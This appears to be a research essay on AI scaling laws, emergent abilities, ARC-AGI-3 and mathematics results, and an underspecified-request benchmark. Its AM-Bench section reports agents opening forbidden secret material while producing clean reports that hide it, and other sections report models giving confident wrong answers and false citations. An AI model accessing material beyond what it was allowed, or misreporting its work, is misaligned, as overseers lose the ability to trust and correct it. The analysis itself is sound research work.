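Making a model ten times larger cuts the size cost by slightly more than half and does nothing to the data cost. Both also use up the same budget, since training takes about $6ND$ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues tested what this implies by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

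| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations ($6ND$) | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Size cost | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data cost | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points higher than Gopher. By the same formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

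Developers had been following earlier advice that, given ten times the compute, they should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. A shortage of training text was therefore at least as good an explanation for the failures of models like GPT-3 as their size, which people had blamed.

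The 20-to-1 ratio is a rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. The formula is also less dependable for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

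### What a lower loss leaves open

When the loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. This average covers every kind of text, from recipes to court judgments. The improvement could come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from learning to follow an argument in the few places where that helps. The formula does not distinguish between these, so it cannot predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do.

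In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where an ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. For instance, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters.

Another case supports the view that people gave up on making models larger too early. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar design, later did better than chance.

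The closest case to loosely specified work is training models to follow instructions for tasks they have not seen before. In one study, this training hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. But other researchers soon got the benefit with smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data may lower it.

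In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps are a "mirage" created by how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and each digit is right or wrong independently. If successively larger models get 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the digits right, they are improving steadily, but their share of completely correct answers goes from 0.03 per cent to 1, 8 and 33 per cent, which looks like long failure followed by a breakthrough.

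Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answers was already rising with size while their scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. But multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10 to 24 per cent while a wrong option has 30 per cent, it still gets no credit.

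Some thresholds do not depend on how answers are scored, though. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. The answer depends on what the score is for. In arithmetic, a forecaster can learn more from scoring each digit, but a firm that needs correct totals cares about whole answers. On a loosely specified task, people would have to agree on what deserves partial credit before they could say whether progress was sudden.

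Making a model larger can also make its results worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. This might happen, for example, if a firm tells a model that its invoices use "net" to mean "including tax". A larger model may have learned the usual meaning more firmly and be more likely to revert to it.

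The contest identified eleven tasks on which larger models did worse, using models with up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute, and only four of the eleven tasks still showed a decline. On several others, performance fell and then recovered as models grew. Giving the model an example, or letting it write out its reasoning, helped further. A decline or improvement seen across a few model sizes may therefore not continue at larger ones.

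### More computing without more parameters

Model size affects how much computing a model uses, but developers can change that amount without changing the size. They can pretrain the model on more text (as with Chinchilla), do more reinforcement learning, or let the finished model write out more reasoning before it answers.

The computation needed for this last method can be estimated in the same way as for training. Of the six operations per parameter per token in training, about two are used to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A finished model needs only the first two. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens therefore uses about as much computation as one with 70 billion parameters that writes 1,000, roughly $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The smaller model can use the extra tokens to check a result or try another approach, but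 not to recover knowledge it never stored.

OpenAI seems to have shifted compute from pretraining to other uses in GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows. From around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models let developers improve models much more through post-training.

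Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train can match one that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The figures are rough, vary between benchmarks, and exclude experiments before the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total research compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

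GPT-4.5 also shows the limits of a large pretraining run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, and Epoch AI gives programming and search as examples. Post-training can use automatic checks for programming, so GPT-5's success there is little evidence about requests that have no such check. That success is evidence against the simplest version of Cotra and Karnofsky's argument, in which the number of parameters is the limit, but weaker evidence against their broader claim about computing power.

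Even this comparison relies on estimates, because developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models. Researchers can test claims about size directly only on open families, such as Meta's LLaMA, BigScience's BLOOM and Alibaba's Qwen3, whose models come in several known sizes. Models within a family may still differ in more than size. For example, Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and the 65-billion version on 1.4 trillion.

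### Wrong answers instead of no answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether models become better at holding back from answering when they are likely to be wrong. They studied 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models. Some had only pretraining, while others were trained further to follow instructions or to suit human preferences.

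The researchers asked questions of five kinds:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- solving anagrams;
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another place;
- answering science questions;
- transforming a text, for example by shortening the keynote talks in a conference timetable and moving everything after them.

The researchers worded each question 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model gave no answer). They also surveyed people about how hard the questions looked.

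The larger models with further training were correct more often and depended less on how a question was worded. But they avoided questions much less often, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had given no answer. People who checked the answers frequently missed errors on the hard questions.

The larger models were still not dependable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent on the easiest questions. The researchers give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", yet succeeds when the same sum is written with a plus sign. This makes delegation difficult, because people decide which tasks to hand over partly by how easy they look.

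The paper's title attributes the problem to both size and instruction training, but the evidence that size contributes is weaker. Avoidance differs most clearly between models with only pretraining and models with further training. BLOOM and LLaMA provide nine pairs of the same model with and without this further training, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of size. They could not do so for GPT-4, whose size is missing from their list of models.

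Some of the avoidance that disappeared was also accidental rather than cautious. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as avoidant if the model continued the text without answering, which models with only pretraining often do. Teaching a model to answer questions removes these accidental non-answers along with any useful admissions of ignorance. The researchers later posted examples of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as anecdotal.

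### Noticing that a question is flawed

The questions in that study all had answers, so a model that knew enough never had a reason to object. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of research-level mathematics, adds problems where objecting is the right response. It contains 340 difficult problems collected from mathematicians, and 99 others that were rejected because they contradicted themselves, left out an assumption or had no unique answer. On these 99, a model gets credit only for explaining what is wrong. A numerical answer counts as a failure, as does a refusal that ignores the mathematics.

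The missing assumptions make this test more like loosely specified work than most mathematics benchmarks are. But unlike a mathematician, who can reject an incomplete problem, a clerk usually has to work with an incomplete request.

Son and colleagues gave every model three tries at each problem. The following figures for Qwen3 are the percentage of problems on which at least one try succeeded:

| Parameters | Difficult problems solved | Flaws noticed |
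|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 14 billion | 12.1 | 21.2 |
| 32 billion | 15.3 | 28.3 |

The ability to solve the difficult problems rises steadily with model size. Son and colleagues correctly conclude that noticing flaws does not follow the same pattern, but size still made a difference, since the two largest models in the table noticed the most flaws.

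Size seems much less important in a later version of Qwen3, which was trained differently. The 4-billion-parameter model detected 24 of the 99 flaws, the 30-billion model detected 21, and the 235-billion model detected only five. That drop is too large to be chance, and it is unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge, since the largest model is far better at mathematics than the smallest. Something in their training probably matters more, but the study did not test what.

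Longer reasoning has a similarly mixed effect. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used more reasoning effort and had room for five times as many tokens, it solved 29.7 per cent of the difficult problems, up from 18.5. It noticed flaws in 55.6 per cent of the flawed problems, down from 60.6. That drop is only five problems and may be chance, but it shows no improvement like the one in solving. Qwen3's largest model improved on both when given room for more tokens, solving 22.4 per cent of the difficult problems instead of 15.0 and noticing nine flaws instead of five.

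All eleven main models, which date from 2025 and early 2026, missed the flaw in more than half of their tries. The open model GLM-5 had the highest detection rate at 49.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-5 at 43.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.6. Yet GLM-5 detected 73.7 per cent of the flaws at least once in three tries, so it could evidently detect many flaws that it missed on other tries.

### Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next

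Inconsistency of this kind is the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether a model that fails makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt, and divide its error accordingly:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always files an invoice under the same wrong supplier has bias but no variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

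Researchers gave models each question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, and the tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and repairs to real software. When models reasoned longer on a question, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but variance made up a clearly larger share of their error.

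When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning is therefore not necessarily harmful. When an attempt runs long on its own, it may be because the model is having trouble.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance also fell. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They conclude that size alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistent failure.

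A rising share of variance is less alarming than "incoherence" makes it sound, because the share can rise while a model becomes more accurate and more consistent. Suppose two models estimate a cost of 100 euros. The smaller model's estimates average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, so its squared bias is 400, its variance is 100, and variance makes up 20 per cent of its error. The larger model's estimates average 95 with a standard deviation of 8, so its squared bias is 25, its variance is 64, and variance makes up 72 per cent of its error. RobertM, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the researchers switch between the technical meaning of incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

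Variance matters in practice because it cannot always be averaged away. Averaging several attempts at a multiple-choice question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. But Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the world often cannot be undone, so an agent paying an invoice, for example, cannot make several attempts and average them.

The main tasks in Hägele and colleagues' study all had a defined right answer, because bias can't be measured without one. AM-Bench provides more direct evidence about loosely specified work, since it compares models within the same family on incomplete requests. Hägele and colleagues do worry that if developers train a model on a score that misstates what they want, this mistake in the goal would account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics,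 which rewarded answers for including things, suggest how this could happen. A model that learned better from such rubrics would produce overlong answers more consistently.

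## Can systems solve new problems when the answer can be checked?

The strongest evidence that models do more than repeat familiar patterns comes from problems whose solutions they could not have seen in training. Some are puzzles and theorems with private solutions, and others are questions that nobody had answered before. All the answers can be checked, by methods ranging from a program that compares two grids to review by a group of mathematicians.

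### Finding a rule from a few examples

Chollet argued that a high score after a lot of practice is weak evidence of intelligence, so he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to leave little room for practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first set, from 2019, stayed below 20 per cent until 2024.

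Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor, require several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. In an invented example, the solver must let every coloured block fall to the bottom of the grid, delete any row that is now full, and paint the tallest remaining column red. The solver can't tell which column to paint before working through the first two steps, and has to discover all three steps from the puzzle's examples.

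OpenAI's o3 solved about 3 per cent of these puzzles in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, solved 24 per cent, and in 2026 the best systems solved more than 90 per cent.

Models can't get such scores by recalling old answers, because the test puzzles have their own rules. But developers had plenty of time to study the format, and they can generate thousands of similar puzzles and use the answers as verifiable rewards. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version, warns that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become open to overfitting once developers collect training data aimed at them. A model trained on enough similar puzzles may already have learned the usual operations, such as falling, filling and mirroring, and only need to find the right combination. Lake and Baroni's second network learned to recombine words in much the same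 way. Recombining familiar operations is a real ability, but a narrower one than coping with an unfamiliar kind of situation.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with simple turn-based games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) explains that players have to work out from what they see how the game behaves and what completes a level. After each move, a model receives a text version of the picture and the current level number, so reaching the next level is the clearest sign that it has found the goal.

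One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played it in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra began with a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

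The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that takes many more moves to finish a level gets only part of the credit. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. A score of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that a system solved half the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, although people can solve all of them.

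The best score was about 0.5 per cent when the games came out. In the following months, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, the plain interface ARC Prize uses for every developer's models.

With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness could matter so much. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a list of moves and some brief notes. When this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's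 score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize then ran Astra itself with both features switched on, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. These are some of its results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
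|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At the lowest setting, the system should have little private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. Much of that gain presumably comes from a better record of the game.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The right figure for measuring progress from one model to the next is 62.7 per cent. But 99.9 is the better guide to whether a system can discover a goal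 that nobody has told it, because the Provider Adapter tells the model nothing about the games and only lets it keep its earlier thoughts, as people do between moves.

Scores from harnesses that outsiders build for the games need more caution. Strands Agents reports that its open-source harness scored 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, more than three times that model's official score. This is the vendor's own result, and builders can try out their harnesses on the 25 public games first.

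With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is evidence against the objection that the model simply tries everything until something works. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it eventually solved a game. Astra may have considered many possibilities before each move, and that computing is expensive, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game. Still, considering possibilities before acting is very different from trying them all in the game, and is preferable in an agent whose mistakes cost money.

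### Mathematics with private answers

Mathematics offers problems that are much harder and less artificial. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI with definite answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, Epoch AI's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

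A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, so Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) asked for complete proofs in *First Proof*. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody checked how much people helped the systems.

According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI used an unreleased model and at one point thought at least six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. For some problems, OpenAI staff picked the best of several attempts. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the process was not a properly controlled test.

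The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four publicly available systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and without human help. About 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if any errors were so easy to fix that nobody would need to check the correction. The organisers had earlier tried the ten problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any.

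For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof. ProofCouncil, a harness that academics built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did best and cost $3,186 to run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own cost $117 and solved about two fewer problems. These counts are slightly uncertain because some proofs fell close to the pass mark, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

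A third round, in October 2026, gave systems one attempt at each of ten new problems, again without human help. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none.

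*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the marking changed. Those changes also make two extra solved problems only weak evidence that the systems improved. The new marking penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no sound proof. Anthropic's harness, Siege, solved three problems and left some others blank.

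These rounds weaken the objection that AI succeeds in mathematics only through enormous amounts of search. ProofCouncil spent about 50 times as much as Astra alone for two more solutions, but $36 is cheap for seven research-level proofs.

The referees' comments give a better idea of how new the solutions were. In the second round, the mathematician Richard Schwartz set a variant of his theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be, worded so that his published proof would not apply directly. Three systems solved it by translating that proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line and reused its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Schwartz had expected a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

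How long a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to whether a system can solve it. One system found a correct proof for a problem about random fluctuations along a line, which had taken its human authors four to five weeks. The system's proof took a different route from theirs and impressed the referees. Yet no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it.

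Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best when a problem resembled published results. This partly supports the claim that models rely on familiar patterns. But much of what mathematicians do is also recognising that an old proof applies in a new setting and adapting it correctly.

Checking the proofs took a lot of work. The systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Citations improved in the third round, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

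### Questions that nobody had answered

If a problem is truly unsolved, a system has no solution to copy, but "open" on a list of problems means only that the list's maintainer has not seen a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he did not know about.

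Later claims are based on actual proofs. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added ten more results in August. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family of published results answers one problem, more than nine in ten problems produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. That success rate is excellent for open problems in mathematics, but it is useful only because someone can tell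 the successes from the failures.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and nobody outside the company can run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore recommends treating the single-prompt claim as unverified. His doubt is about how much help the model had, which matters for judging its abilities. Mathematicians can check separately whether the proofs are correct, without using the model.

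About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI released its August results, nobody has to trust the model about a proof that Lean accepts, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that one group also argues that parts of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, do not match their Lean versions, though the group does not claim that the original proof is wrong.

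Comparing the statements is at least much less work than reading the whole proof. *LeanReviewBench* describes one large Lean project in which a tool narrowed 227 connected definitions and results to 14 for a person to review.

The results without a Lean version are less secure. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and it revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Some papers in the collection build on others, so an error in one can spread. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automatic checker, OSVerify, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

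Other AI systems are not yet a dependable substitute for Lean or experts in checking proofs. The same notes describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Leading models checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that affected it in three places.

OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the October results, and experts will need a long time to read them. But the claim that models only repeat familiar patterns no longer fits the evidence, which includes the games and the unpublished First Proof problems, where experts graded complete proofs. Models may still work mostly by adapting and combining known methods, and the referees' reports give some support to this weaker claim.

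### A hidden goal and a missing goal

The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game does not know the goal, which is defined in the game's program. A manager who tells a clerk to "deal with the invoices" may also have a definite goal in mind, perhaps that every undisputed invoice is paid by Friday. The clerk's problem is then similar to the player's, and success in the games is some evidence that a system could solve it.

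The clerk's job is harder than the game in some ways, though. The game moves on to the next level when the player guesses correctly, but the clerk gets no such confirmation, and a wrong guess may send money to the wrong account. If the manager says nothing, she could approve or could simply not have looked yet. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

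The manager may also not have decided what she wants. For example, the firm might be unable to pay everyone this month, and she might not have considered whether to protect its cash or its relationship with a longtime supplier. A system can't discover her goal by exploring, because she doesn't have one yet. Simon's client was in the same position before any drawings of the house existed. A useful assistant would set out the choices and their consequences so that she could decide. Game scores and checked proofs don't measure how well a system does this.

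Mathematics also has loosely specified goals, such as finding good conjectures and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

One of their own problems was looser than it looked. In everyday terms, you divide a kilogram of flour into bags of any sizes and keep each bag with probability $p$. For which values of $p$ is the chance of keeping at least $p$ kilograms always at least $p$? With three equal bags and $p = 0.4$, you need to keep two bags or more, and the chance of that is

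$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

so the statement fails for 0.4. It may well hold for every $p$ up to one third, but nobody has proved that. The authors of the problem could prove it only for values up to $10^{-46}$.

ProofCouncil missed the connection to another conjecture on which the authors' proof depends. But it proved the statement for a different set of values, including a family that appears to be new (2/7, 2/9 and so on), and showed that the statement fails for every value above one third except 1/2 and 1. The question did not specify how much of an answer would be enough, but all three referees accepted this one as sufficient and asked only for minor revisions.

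## What happens when information is missing from the request?

An agent that fails at "deal with the invoices" may have misread the request, or it may be unable to handle invoices. To separate these explanations, researchers take a task that agents can usually do, remove part of the instructions and keep the intended result the same. Agents do much worse without the missing instructions, though some of the lowest scores are due in large part to how the researchers marked them.

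### One task, seven requests

AM-Bench, from October 2026, is the largest of these experiments. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory or transcribing a recording. For each task they wrote one full request and six looser ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every request three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

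In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. In the ambiguous version, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives only the file's location and a list of things the agent must not open. In both cases, the agent passes only if it submits the number of lines.

In another task, the agent writes a sales report. The full request specifies the authoritative source. The version with ambiguous context mentions only "available task sources", and the version with missing context also leaves out how to submit the report.

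The researchers scored two things separately. Completion means that the agent produced the intended result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it kept to the rules in the full request, including any that the loose version had left out. A run succeeds only if it passes on both counts. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
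|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

When the goal or the context was unclear, agents left the work unfinished in most runs. Compliance stayed high, partly because an agent that stops early has few chances to break a rule. When the context was unclear, agents also used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with the full request, probably because they were looking for possible sources and comparing them.

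The low scores for unclear goals are hard to interpret. An agent that responds to "a suitable summary" with three good sentences about the file gets no credit, because the hidden specification requires a line count. The score therefore measures how often agents matched the hidden specification, not how often they did something sensible. People might not guess that they should count the lines either. The main results include no human baseline, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 76.5 to 12.5 per cent is due to a weakness in the agents and how much to a request that nobody could have met.

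The 300-second time limit matters less for these comparisons. Between 4 and 10 per cent of runs timed out, and excluding them raises the success rates by at most three percentage points without changing their order.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

Unclear constraints had almost the opposite effect from unclear goals. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more runs than with the full request, but every completed run broke a rule.

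All 20 combinations of model and harness had a success rate of exactly zero in this condition, and the sample task that Huang and colleagues publish explains much of that result. The agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of one tool warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and adds an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet as a result fails on compliance. The instructions for writing the loose versions generally allow such additions, so other tasks may contain them too. The zero success rate therefore reflects the design of the test more than the ability of the agents.

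There is still a good reason to score whether a system follows unstated rules. A manager who asks a clerk to arrange a meeting doesn't usually tell him not to read colleagues' personnel files, but she would be right to object if he read them.

The version with ambiguous constraints is fairer, because it still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material. Agents completed 72.3 per cent of these runs, and more than half of the completed runs broke a rule. Even here, the tool's description presents the packet as part of the submission process, so an agent may have to open the packet to learn that it contains secrets. A cautious agent would have left it closed, since scheduling a meeting doesn't require it.

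These violations may not show in the finished work. In a task about website logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve reports, six from full requests and six from requests with ambiguous constraints. All twelve were byte-for-byte identical, although the model had opened secret material in some of the runs. Anyone checking only the reports would have accepted them all. A verifiable reward based only on the final output would therefore reinforce the runs that broke the rules as strongly as the runs that kept them.

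### Why the leading models lost their lead

With full requests, the two OpenAI models did best. Averaged over the four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 84 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 82, with DeepSeek V4 Flash close behind, also at about 82. On the six loose versions, Flash came first with 24.8 per cent, while Sol came fourth with 17.0 and Luna last with 13.6. Flash's lead over the two OpenAI models on the loose versions was much wider than their lead over Flash with full requests.

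The OpenAI models, Sol and Luna, left 60 and 64 per cent of the loose runs incomplete without running out of time, compared with 51 per cent for Flash. Asking more questions does not explain why they fell behind, because Sol asked one in 13.2 per cent of the runs and Luna in 6.8, compared with 15.9 for Flash. Some of the incomplete runs may have contained a competent answer to a different reading of the request, which would also count as incomplete, but the published figures do not show how many.

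Flash's lead shrinks when the same request has to succeed repeatedly. Flash succeeded at least once in three runs on 39.9 per cent of the loose requests, compared with 23.9 per cent for Sol. It succeeded in all three runs on 11.0 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for Sol. Much of Flash's advantage therefore came from successes it did not repeat, as one would expect if its guesses varied more from run to run, and someone who delegates a job once gets only one of those guesses.

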